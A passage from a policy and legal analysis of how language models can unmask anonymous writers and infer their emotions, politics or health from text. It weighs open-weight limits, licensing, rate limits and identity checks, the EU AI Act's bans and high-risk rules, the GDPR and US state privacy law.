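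Hardware still limits who can use open-weight models. The strongest ones need expensive computers, and small ones did badly in Haman's sorting test. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best models within a year. Police forces and data brokers can afford better equipment anyway.

### Licences, and limits on publishing weights

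In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some future models might be too risky to release with downloadable weights. They proposed that developers assess the risks before release and, if they are too high, offer hosted access or a staged release instead. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

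Such a limit would come too late for text analysis, since capable models are already in circulation. It would also need international agreement, because an American law could not prevent the Chinese company Z.ai from publishing the next version of GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranks as the best open-weight model in cybersecurity.

Licensing would let a government control developers. A company would apply to a regulator, show how it had tested its model and accept conditions. The regulator could withdraw the licence if the company broke those conditions. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed a similar scheme to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. The United States has not adopted it, and President Trump's June 2026 order ruled out using the order's testing scheme as a basis for compulsory licensing.

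In practice the government has come closer to licensing than the order implies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei doesn't name the models or give the reasons. Anthropic has publicly recorded one interruption, in which Mythos 5 became unavailable and some US organisations regained access only after the government approved it and lifted export controls.

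The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill in the House, would require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed outside auditor, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The developers themselves would not need a licence.

A licence could help with text analysis because the regulator wouldn't have to tell legitimate users from harmful ones. It could require every developer to measure how often a model identifies anonymous writers, keep query records and limit bulk use. But the government would be a customer as well as the regulator, and an agency that wants to use models to read people's posts has little reason to make developers weaken that ability.

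### The case for limits on bulk use

Access limits can be worthwhile even if they don't stop every misuse. Practical obscurity didn't stop every misuse either, but it protected people by making searches laborious. Rate limits, which restrict how many requests an account can make in a given period, could restore some of that difficulty, especially when combined with identity checks.

If a provider limited each ordinary account to 20 searches a day like those Lermen and colleagues ran, unmasking 100,000 people would take one account nearly 14 years, but 500 accounts could do it in ten days. Getting 500 accounts is easy if each requires only an email address. If each requires a passport and a live selfie, an attacker has to recruit 500 people, any of whom might report the scheme.

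The operator could switch to an open-weight model, but would then have to obtain suitable computers and set up the search tools, which many people would not bother to do. Identity checks could also deter someone from finding a single person, which rate limits would not prevent. A stalker might hesitate to search for a victim's address on a service that knows his name, and if he did it anyway, the records could help the police.

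Legitimate customers also read in bulk, so any limit low enough to hinder a data broker would also stop the phone company from processing its million messages. A provider could raise the limit for customers who explain whose writing they want to analyse and why, but it would have to accept many of those explanations without proof.

### Objections: states, anonymity and large firms

The organisations most able to profile a whole population are also the ones most likely to pass a check on who can use a model. ICE's tip line already runs on commercial models that Palantir supplied. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. The statement concerned the government's testing programme, so it isn't evidence of spying, but no provider is likely to reject the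 NSA for lack of credentials.

Contracts can restrict government customers to some extent. OpenAI's terms for its government cyber tier permit lawful defensive work and forbid offensive operations. An equivalent contract for text analysis would have to prohibit specific kinds of lawful analysis, because requiring only that the agency's analysis be lawful would exclude very little in the United States.

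Identity checks also remove the anonymity of the people they are meant to protect. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona Identities, the contractor that handles Anthropic's checks, collects templates of users' facial geometry. Anthropic says Persona holds the ID images and selfies, nobody uses them to train models, and it will disclose verification data when valid legal process requires it. TechRadar found that some users still worried about other uses of their data.

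This risk may be tolerable for most customers, but it is greater for a dissident who wants a model to check whether her pseudonymous posts reveal her identity. She would have to attach her legal name to an account that contains those posts, and a court order could then identify her even if the model could not. The retained records would also contain the writing of people who never used the service, along with any traits the model had inferred about them.

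The restrictions may also benefit large firms. Apple and Microsoft were among the first organisations with access to Mythos, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?*. When OpenAI assesses applicants for its cyber programme, it considers how much they could strengthen the wider security field, which favours companies with many customers. Anthropic has made its lowest cyber tier easier to enter by letting individuals apply and aiming to decide within two days. A freelance security researcher can point to flaws she has found and reported, but a freelance journalist who wants to analyse a politician's messages may have no similar record. A large data broker can assign a legal department to the application.

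## The EU AI Act's rules on particular uses

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates what people use AI for, apart from its separate class for models with systemic risk. A screening firm therefore has the same duties whether it runs an open-weight model on its own computers or rents a closed one. Limits on access, by contrast, depend on knowing who the customer is. Regulating use should suit text analysis, because the harm depends mostly on the use, and the Act covers many uses in hiring, policing and border control. But several of its strictest rules apply only to biometric data, such as faces and voices, so they don't cover a model that draws the same inference from words.

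### Bans, high-risk uses and notices

Article 5 of the Act bans a short list of practices outright. The bans took effect on February 2, 2025, and authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking one. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that an amending law of July 2026 added two bans, but these concern sexual material.

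High-risk uses are legal but regulated. Annex III, a list at the end of the Act, names them in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and migration. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent staff to the oversight. The list is exhaustive, so a landlord who has a model read applicants' posts before choosing a tenant is not a high-risk user, because renting out flats isn't on it. (AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk, but this matters little for text analysis.)

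Article 50 requires notices in certain situations. For example, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and deployers of emotion recognition systems must inform the people exposed to them. Article 50 does not require anyone to tell a writer that a model has read her posts and inferred her politics. She has a right to know only if the use is high-risk and the system makes, or helps make, decisions about her.

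### The ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Its wording doesn't restrict the kind of data a system uses, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) limit the ban to systems that use biometric data. That limit comes from Article 3(39), which defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The ban doesn't use that term, but the guidelines apply the definition to it for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

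The guidelines therefore place inferring emotions from written text outside the ban. Their example, a system that judges the tone of an article, is very different from a manager reading staff messages, but a later passage excludes every system that infers emotions without biometric data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the ban means.

The Act defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics". This includes a person's typing rhythm, because it records how their fingers move, but excludes the words they type.

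| What the software analyses | To infer an employee's emotions | To infer a customer's emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | Banned | Legal, but high-risk |
| Rhythm of typing | Banned | Legal, but high-risk |
| Words of a chat message | Not banned; high-risk if the employer uses it to monitor and evaluate staff | Neither banned nor high-risk as emotion recognition |

Suppose an employee types "Fine. I'll do it again" to her supervisor. Her employer may not use software to infer anger from the way she hits the keys, but the ban doesn't stop it from using software to infer anger from her words. If she says the sentence on the phone, the employer may not use software to infer anger from her tone. The guidelines don't discuss transcripts, but their reasoning about text suggests that Article 5 would allow the employer to have software transcribe the call and then ask an LLM how angry she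 seems in the transcript. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is also unclear whether the ban covers a system that can infer emotions but whose main job is something else, such as transcribing meetings.

The European Commission interprets the ban strictly when the data is biometric. "Workplace" includes remote work, recruitment and probation, and the medical exception does not allow an employer to monitor staff for stress or burnout. A call centre may analyse employees' voices to train them, but only if the results don't reach human resources and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion.

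The behavioural examples in the guidelines all involve movements or signals of the body, so a court would have to go well beyond them to count writing style as a behavioural characteristic. A lawyer could still argue that it is one, because the peer-review test by Desai and colleagues suggests that a person's prose can be as distinctive as their walk.

It is also unclear whether the ban covers intentions. Article 3(39) mentions "emotions or intentions", while the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that detects from an employee's face in video calls that she plans to resign. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban covers intentions. The European Commission's guidelines include them in passing but never define them. Their closest example is a student who is "furious and about to become violent", which combines an emotion with a prediction.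 The question would become important if lawmakers extended the ban to text, since an employer reading staff messages may care less about who is sad than who plans to leave or join a union.

### Sensitive traits, social scores and predicted crimes

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. These are largely the traits people fear having inferred about them, but the ban excludes text because it applies only to biometric data. The European Commission gives the example of a banned system that infers social media users' politics from the photos they upload in order to send them targeted political messages. The ban would not cover a system that used the photos' captions instead, though a separate EU regulation forbids using such sensitive data to profile people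 for online political advertising.

The ban on social scoring has no biometric condition and is the one most likely to apply to text analysis. Article 5(1)(c) covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or their "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics. The resulting score must lead to worse treatment, and that treatment must meet at least one further condition:

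- it happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from
- it is unjustified, or out of proportion to the person's behaviour

The ban covers private companies as well as governments. The European Commission's examples of banned systems include a welfare agency's fraud detector that uses claimants' behaviour on social platforms, and a life insurer's system that sets premiums using unrelated spending data from a bank. An insurer's system that inferred illness from forum posts would be hard to distinguish from the second example.

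Rejecting the job applicant because of old forum posts also seems to meet the conditions for banned social scoring. Yet the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a very similar product as high-risk, which implies that some versions are legal. The product checks applicants' backgrounds, including their "social network history", and flags "controversial online activity". The draft says that a ban takes priority when a system falls under both sets of rules, but neither document specifies how old or irrelevant a post must be before a background check becomes illegal social scoring. EU consumer credit law is clearer because it forbids lenders to take information from social networks when they assess whether someone can repay a loan.

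Article 5(1)(d) bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime. Police would probably break this ban if they had a model read everyone's posts and list likely terrorists based on temperament. The ban does not apply when AI supports a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime, and text can supply those facts. In one of the European Commission's examples of legal use, the suspects have taken part in dark web chats about buying weapons. The political police in the earlier example want to know who is hostile to the government, not who will commit a crime, so this ban would not stop them. The ban on social scoring might, if they punished the people they identified.

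### High-risk uses of text

Annex III covers much more text analysis than the bans do, because most of its entries describe a purpose without mentioning the type of data. The examples below come from the draft guidelines or follow from the wording of the entries.

| Area | Text analysis that makes a system high-risk | Text analysis that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Scoring applicants' written answers; searching social media for candidates; checking applicants' online history | Filing CVs in a searchable database; tracking anonymised comments about the employer |
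| Managing workers | Evaluating staff by their messages; assigning tasks by inferred personality | Answering new employees' questions about company policy |
| Policing | Profiling a suspect from messages; judging how reliable a written statement is as evidence | A bank's own checks for money laundering |
| Migration and asylum | Judging from posts whether a visitor is a risk; helping to assess an asylum claim | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders and marking exact duplicates |

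The entry for managing workers partly closes the gap in the emotion ban. An employer that scores staff on the mood of their chat messages will have to follow the high-risk rules if it uses the scores to monitor and evaluate them. But these rules only require the employer to take care when scoring staff this way, whereas the ban would forbid it.

Providers can exempt a system from the high-risk rules if it does only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The European Commission wants to keep these exemptions narrow. A system that sorts visa documents loses its exemption if it ranks them, labels some as "less useful" or comments on an applicant's credibility. A system also doesn't qualify just because a human makes the final decision. This approach is stricter than the reasoning that kept the US Department of Homeland Security's address-finding tool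 out of the high-impact class.

A listed system that infers personal attributes can hardly ever be exempted from the high-risk category, because any listed system that profiles people is high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's health, reliability or economic situation. The weak point is that the provider decides whether its system profiles people, subject to later checks by the authorities.

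The Act covers deanonymization much less well. Its entry on remote identification requires biometric data, so it could cover software that identifies the sender of a fraudulent message by typing rhythm, but not software that does so by writing style. The migration entry is wider because it includes systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons" in border control and does not mention biometrics. It could therefore apply to an agency that uses an LLM to identify who runs a secret account that it suspects belongs to a visa applicant.

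### When a general chatbot does a high-risk job

The Act assigns duties for high-risk uses according to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A recruiter might paste 50 applicants' posts into a general-purpose chatbot and ask it to rank the applicants by reliability. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the company that makes the chatbot may never have sold it as a hiring tool.

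If those materials clearly exclude hiring, the recruiter has changed the purpose. Under Article 25, the recruiter's firm then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says this may happen to organisations that use tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, because the user chooses the specific task.

But if the company presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft would treat the chatbot as high-risk from the start, particularly where such uses are easy to foresee. A sentence in the terms of service excluding those uses would not be enough if the company's advertisements showed recruiters using the chatbot to rank CVs.

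This gives AI companies a strong reason to write careful exclusions, which would move the duties to their customers. A small recruitment agency can't document how another company trained a model, and many agencies won't realise that a single prompt has made them a provider. The company hosting the chatbot is better placed to notice. But if exclusions did not count, the rule could make nearly all general-purpose products high-risk, because they have so many uses.

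The European Commission expects providers to do more than prohibit banned practices in their terms of use. Providers should build in safeguards where feasible and act when they learn of misuse, but they don't have to monitor everything their customers do. The Commission accepts that a provider may not know whether a customer is inferring emotions in an office or in a setting where doing so is legal.

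The draft guidelines' position on chatbots could still change. The draft was published on May 19, 2026, and was open for comments until June 23, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). Jones Day expected the final version before the high-risk rules start to apply.

### National security and the delay to 2027

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption covers anyone working for those purposes, including a private contractor who reads intercepted messages for an intelligence agency. If police use the same software to investigate crime, the Act applies to that use, and a company that sells one product for both purposes must make it comply. The intelligence agency can still use the product for national security without following the Act's rules.

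The EU's Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state, which includes preventing terrorism and other activities that could seriously destabilise a country. A government might try to stretch this definition to cover a protest movement. The court has held that a national security purpose does not by itself free a member state from EU law, but the AI Act contains its own national security exemption, so this principle limits governments less under the Act than under other laws.

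The high-risk rules also do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on July 8, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028, for products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, confirms the new dates.

According to the European Commission's draft, a system already on the market before the cut-off date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A police force could therefore use an older system to profile suspects from their messages for several more years without following these rules. In the meantime, the gap between the rules for voice and text at work is at its widest, because employers are banned from analysing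 the anger in employees' voices but have no high-risk duties when they analyse their chat messages.

### Should the ban cover text?

Recital 44 of the Act, which explains the emotion ban, begins with doubts about the science. It says that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express them the same way, so the systems are unreliable and do not generalise well. This is a good objection to software that treats a frown as anger. It is weaker for software that reads text, because people often state their feelings in words. Even so, a tired employee's one-line reply is much harder to interpret than the clear cases in Haman's test.

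A better argument for the biometric condition is that without it, inferring any emotion from text at work would be illegal, and almost every office chatbot would break the law. An LLM can't rewrite a rude email politely without recognising that it is rude. Software that looks for bullying in a school's chat groups has to detect hostility, and a company that summarises its staff survey wants to know what people are unhappy about. Fines can reach 7 per cent of turnover, and the European Commission says that the bans need to be interpreted narrowly because the penalties are so high.

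However, the ban exists largely because employees and students are in a weak position, and recital 44 mentions the intrusion as well as the errors. These problems arise whether the employer analyses a voice or a message. Better accuracy makes the intrusion worse, since an employee has more to fear from a system that correctly detects her resentment. Text is also easier to collect, because companies already store years of messages and can search them all at once.

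Europe's data protection authorities proposed a broader rule while the Act was being drafted. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes their joint opinion that using AI to infer emotions "is highly undesirable and should be prohibited", with exceptions for certain health and research uses. The quoted wording covers all settings and does not mention biometric data, so it would have applied to text as well. It would also have outlawed the phone company's sorting of complaints, which is a lot to give up to protect employees.

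Regulators can act against emotion analysis without classifying the data as biometric. Hungary's data protection authority did so in 2022, when it relied on general data protection law to order Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recordings of calls.

The European Commission could revise its guidelines so that the ban covers emotion analysis of workers' messages, since the ban's wording does not mention biometrics, though a court might reject that interpretation. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, but this would only make them high-risk. Without waiting for the Commission, member states can pass laws that protect workers better than the Act does. The Act also allows collective agreements that do the same.

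The exception for training in call centres suggests how such a law could avoid banning ordinary software. The law could let employers use tools that detect emotion in text but forbid them to share a named employee's results with managers or use them in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. Office chatbots and anonymous staff surveys would remain legal. Enforcement would be difficult, because a manager who has read that an employee is resentful can give another reason for not promoting her.

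## Data protection law and what is inferred from text

Hungary's data protection authority could act against Budapest Bank because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data. The data need not be biometric, so the GDPR can apply to a forum post as easily as to a recorded call. How far it applies to text analysis depends on whether the writer is identifiable, whether a model's conclusions about her count as personal data, and who is responsible for those conclusions. The EU's Court of Justice has mostly decided these points in the writer's favour. American state privacy laws protect her much less because they exempt most of what people post in public.

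### When a post is personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's data protection authorities. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, text is personal data if it relates to a person whom someone has identified or could identify.

The Court of Justice considered both conditions in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without having told the writers that it would. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release, summarises three findings:

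- A personal opinion is so closely linked to its author that it relates to the author, whatever it is about.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the writers, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte.
- The SRB still had to tell people about the transfer, because it could identify them when it collected their comments.

Under the first finding, nearly everything people post online meets the first condition. The second is harder, because the same text can be personal data for one company and anonymous for another.

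Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to use the means of identifying them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The Court disregards a method if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for instance because the method would take disproportionate effort or is illegal. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 on each attempt to identify someone, which is hardly disproportionate. The law therefore covers more text as deanonymization gets cheaper, even if no legislature amends it. According to the EDPB, anonymous data becomes personal again once the risk is no longer insignificant, and whoever holds it is then accountable for what they do with it.

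Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. If EU law applied to the interviews that Anthropic published, the 43 matches that Wen and Li verified would be enough for the whole set to count as personal data, unless Anthropic handled those transcripts separately. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would bother to identify people, since motives change. It does not treat a contractual ban on re-identification as a legal prohibition, so an AI company's usage policy can't by itself make a text anonymous.

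When judging whether posts are anonymous, the EDPB accepts the general assumption that people obey the law, but not where there is evidence that nobody enforces the ban on unmasking people or that others have broken it in similar situations. This limits a profiling firm's ability to use the circular defence that nobody is reasonably likely to unmask people because the GDPR bans it, so the posts are anonymous and the GDPR doesn't apply.

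Data protection law may apply to the firm even if it never learns who anyone is. For the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from other people so that they can be treated differently, with or without a name. It gives the example of an advertising company that follows people across websites using pseudonyms derived from their devices. By the same reasoning, a firm that marks one forum account as hostile and acts on that has identified the account's owner. A court might not go so far, since the Court of Justice accepted that pseudonymised comments could be anonymous for Deloitte. But Deloitte was working on a valuation related to a bank's collapse and had no reason to single out individual commenters.

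### The attempt to narrow the definition

Millendorf reported in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation* that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to add three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for a company without realistic means of identifying the person. If the company passed it to someone who had those means, it would become personal data only for the recipient. A broker could then have sold pseudonymous posts to a firm that identifies their writers, and possibly only the firm would have had duties under the GDPR.

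The Commission presented this as a clarification based on the Court's rulings. It matches the finding about Deloitte, but the EDPB cites another part of the same judgment. Under that part, data can also be personal for the party that hands it over if the recipient can identify people. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the authority that brought the *SRB* case, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

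National governments rejected it in October 2026, when the Council, which represents them, agreed to keep the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of its position, makes both the sender and the recipient responsible in the broker's situation. The European Parliament had not settled its position by October 22. The final negotiations can't begin until it does, and the current definition applies until they end.

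Some critics think the GDPR already covers too much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have turned it into a "law of everything". LLMs strengthen this complaint, because if a model might identify the writer of almost any paragraph, a small charity that keeps anonymous feedback forms has the same legal duties as a profiling firm.

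### Is a guess about someone personal data?

In an example from the EDPB, the sentence "Green is a popular colour" is not about anyone in particular, but if someone infers from it that Connor likes green, that inference is personal data about Connor, even though it is only a guess. Similarly, a finding that members of a forum tend to vote for the left is a general statistic, but a note that one particular member probably votes that way is personal data.

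The Court's older rulings differ on whether an assessment of what someone has submitted is personal data. In *YS* (2014), it held that an official's legal analysis of an immigrant's application was not personal data, although the facts in it were. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were personal data. A model's remarks about a writer are much closer to the examiner's comments.

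The GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data, including data that reveals political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU considered a Lithuanian official who had failed to file a declaration of interests, which would have had to name his partner. De Bandt's *The Court of Justice of the EU interprets the notion of special categories of personal data in a broad manner* explains that naming the partner would indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that this was enough to make the name sensitive data. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the test as whether data are "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information".

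Taken literally, this would make most writing sensitive, because a capable model can find hints of politics or illness in posts about buses and bin collections. The best available limit comes from a 2019 case in which the Court held that the ban applied to a search engine company only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, would give some of the same leeway to developers who collect sensitive data by accident while gathering training text. They would still have to filter it out beforehand and delete any they found later. The leeway would not cover a firm that uses a model to infer people's politics, because that firm is collecting sensitive data on purpose.

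In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court said that the ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. Another 2023 case concerned Austria's postal service, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies from social and demographic data. A man was upset to learn that the algorithm had linked him to a particular party. The Court held that he could not claim compensation for a breach of data protection law alone and had to show that it had harmed him, though the harm did not have to be serious.

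The right to have errors corrected is less settled. If a firm records a 70 per cent chance that a woman votes for the far right, she can object that she never has, but the firm can reply that it only stated a probability. She may have to reveal how she votes to get the record corrected.

### Who has to comply

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and fewer on a processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a screening firm sends applicants' posts to a hosted model, the firm is the controller, and the AI company is usually its processor. The AI company has a processor's duties even if it doesn't know who wrote the posts, because the EDPB judges whether a processor's data is personal from the controller's point of view. If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer has no role in the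 processing.

In its guidance on training data, the EDPB treats the company that scraped the posts and the developer as separate controllers, each responsible for its own activities, unless they made the decisions together. The scraper is not normally responsible for what the developer later does with the data.

The GDPR tightly restricts automated decisions, but those restrictions were once harder to apply to firms that sell scores and leave the decision to someone else. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency was itself making an automated decision when lenders relied heavily on its scores. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose LLM rates job applicants, if employers nearly always follow the rating.

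The GDPR does not cover an individual's "purely personal or household" activity, but the Court interprets this exemption narrowly. It refused the exemption in 2003 to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a website, and in 2014 to a Czech homeowner whose security camera filmed the street. The GDPR therefore covers someone who identifies an anonymous stranger and posts the name online. A violent former partner who asks a model at home where a woman now lives, and tells nobody, has a stronger claim to the exemption than the volunteer or the homeowner, although criminal law may still apply to what he does next. The exemption does not extend to the company that supplies the model.

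### Public posts under American state law

Congress has not passed a general privacy law for companies, but about 20 states have. These laws typically apply to businesses above a certain size and exclude individuals acting in their private lives. They also exclude publicly available information, which in Virginia covers anything a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. Under the GDPR, a public post is still personal data, though some uses of it can be easier to justify because it is public.

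California's exemption is similar, but its law also lists inferences as a type of personal information if a business uses them to create a profile of someone's characteristics, attitudes or behaviour. The statute's definition of "infer" includes deriving "assumptions", so an inference doesn't have to be right to count. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, advised that businesses must disclose such inferences to people who ask for their data, even those drawn from public sources. The exemption then covered only government records. Since January 2023 it has also covered what people post publicly, and a company could argue that anything it infers from those posts is exempt too. Bonta's reasoning suggests otherwise, but an attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts.

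### One firm under both systems

Suppose a consultancy collects the public posts of 200,000 pseudonymous accounts, asks an LLM which party each writer probably supports, and sells the answers to a campaign. The consultancy doesn't try to find out anyone's name.

| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Are the posts covered? | Probably, because the firm singles out each account | Probably not, because they are public |
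| Is the inferred party covered? | Yes, as sensitive data | Probably, but political opinions are not on the list of sensitive data |
| May the firm make the inference? | Only under an exception, such as explicit consent | Yes |
| Must it inform each writer? | Yes, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | No, a general privacy policy is usually enough |
| What can a writer demand? | Access, correction, deletion, an end to the profiling | Access, correction, an end to the sale |

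In the EU, the firm's best defence would be the exception for sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public". This might cover a user who writes "I'm voting Green on Thursday", but it would not cover one whose politics the model inferred from complaints about parking. Even the first user keeps some protection. In 2024 the Court held that Facebook could not gather other data about the sexual orientation of Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, for advertising just because he had mentioned it at a public event.

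The firm would also need a general legal basis, most likely its "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the writers' interests. In its draft, the EDPB accepts as a rule of thumb that people who post publicly are more likely to expect others to process their data, but adds that they can't always expect this for every purpose, particularly if the website tries to keep scrapers out. The draft covers only AI training, but the weighing would be similar here, and selling someone's presumed politics is harder to defend than training a model. The firm could hardly claim that informing the writers was impossible, since it could message each account.

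The consultancy's project is therefore almost certainly illegal in the EU and probably legal in California. A Californian could ask what the firm had inferred, but she would first have to prove that the account was hers, which would give her name to a company that didn't have it. The ordinary right to deletion would not help much, because it covers only data that a business collected from the person. California's Delete Act is stricter with data brokers. Since August 2026, it has required them to act on deletion requests made through a single state website.

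Virginia's law would protect her even less. It does not classify political opinions as sensitive, and it exempts pseudonymous data from several individual rights if the business keeps the identifying details separate.

### What regulators have acted against

Regulators have punished companies for selling inferences drawn with older methods. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order against Gravy Analytics, a location data broker. The FTC alleged that the company had sold information about people's religious views, political activities and medical decisions, derived from the movements of their phones. The FTC relied on its general power to stop unfair business practices, so it did not need a privacy statute that covered inferences. It could try the same argument against a company that derives the same kinds of information from people's posts. But Gravy settled,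 so no court tested the argument in that case.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind the chatbot Replika, €5 million for processing data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. Replika runs on a language model, but the fine did not concern the chatbot's inferences about anyone.

The GDPR is harder to enforce against companies outside the EU, although it applies to those that monitor people there. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority used it to fine Clearview AI €30.5 million. Clearview, an American firm that built a face-recognition database from online photos, has no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. A consultancy running an open-weight model on a laptop would also be harder to find.

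### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford made the best-known proposal for regulating inferences in 2019. They argued that the GDPR focuses too much on the data that goes into an analysis and too little on the conclusions. Their "right to reasonable inferences" would apply when an inference invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is hard to verify but affects an important decision. Before using it, the company would have to explain:

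- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant to the purpose or decision
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

This would fit LLMs fairly well. A phone company that sorts complaints by mood would have little to justify. An employer that used an LLM to score applicants' personalities would probably fail on reliability, because models agreed poorly with a standard questionnaire. But a company could pass the third test by showing that its model is accurate, and people have more to fear from a model that detects illness or dissent more accurately. Protection would then depend on the first two tests, which require moral judgments that would vary between regulators in different countries.

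Existing law provides part of this right. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that people subject to an automated credit assessment can demand an intelligible explanation of how the company used their data. The ruling doesn't help people who don't know they were assessed.

### Banning inferences, or regulating harm

A legislature could instead forbid companies to infer certain traits without consent. Washington State's 2023 health privacy law comes close because it defines health data to include information that a company infers from non-health data with an algorithm. A ban is easier to understand than a reasonableness test, and it applies whether or not the inference is accurate. But a company can still use a forbidden trait without naming it. The consultancy, for example, could delete its column for political party and sell a list of people "likely to respond to a message about gun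 rights".

Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, thinks listing types of sensitive data is a mistake. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), he argues that because companies can infer sensitive traits from ordinary data, nearly all personal data is potentially sensitive, and any line between sensitive and ordinary data is arbitrary. He wants the law to consider how people use data and what harm or risk results. Under this approach, a moderator would be allowed to search posts for threats, but a stalker would not be allowed to read the same posts to find an address. The approach would also avoid the main difficulty with C-184/20.

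The harm-based approach is weak because victims may be unable to show any harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches to a government list of terrorists and other criminals, because their names were similar. The US Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to sue for damages, because the agency had sent their reports to other companies. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the agency's files. Solove's emphasis on risk would help only if regulators could act before anyone suffered a loss, because American courts would probably still turn away private lawsuits.

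### Free speech, journalism and secrecy

In the United States, any limit on inferences from public text will face a First Amendment challenge. The leading case is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the sale and use, for marketing, of pharmacy records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed. The Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three. It said that creating and sharing information is speech, and objected that the law singled out certain speakers and content. A ban on inferring political views for campaigns would be vulnerable on both grounds. A consultancy that drew such inferences might even have a stronger case than IMS Health did, because anyone may read a public post.

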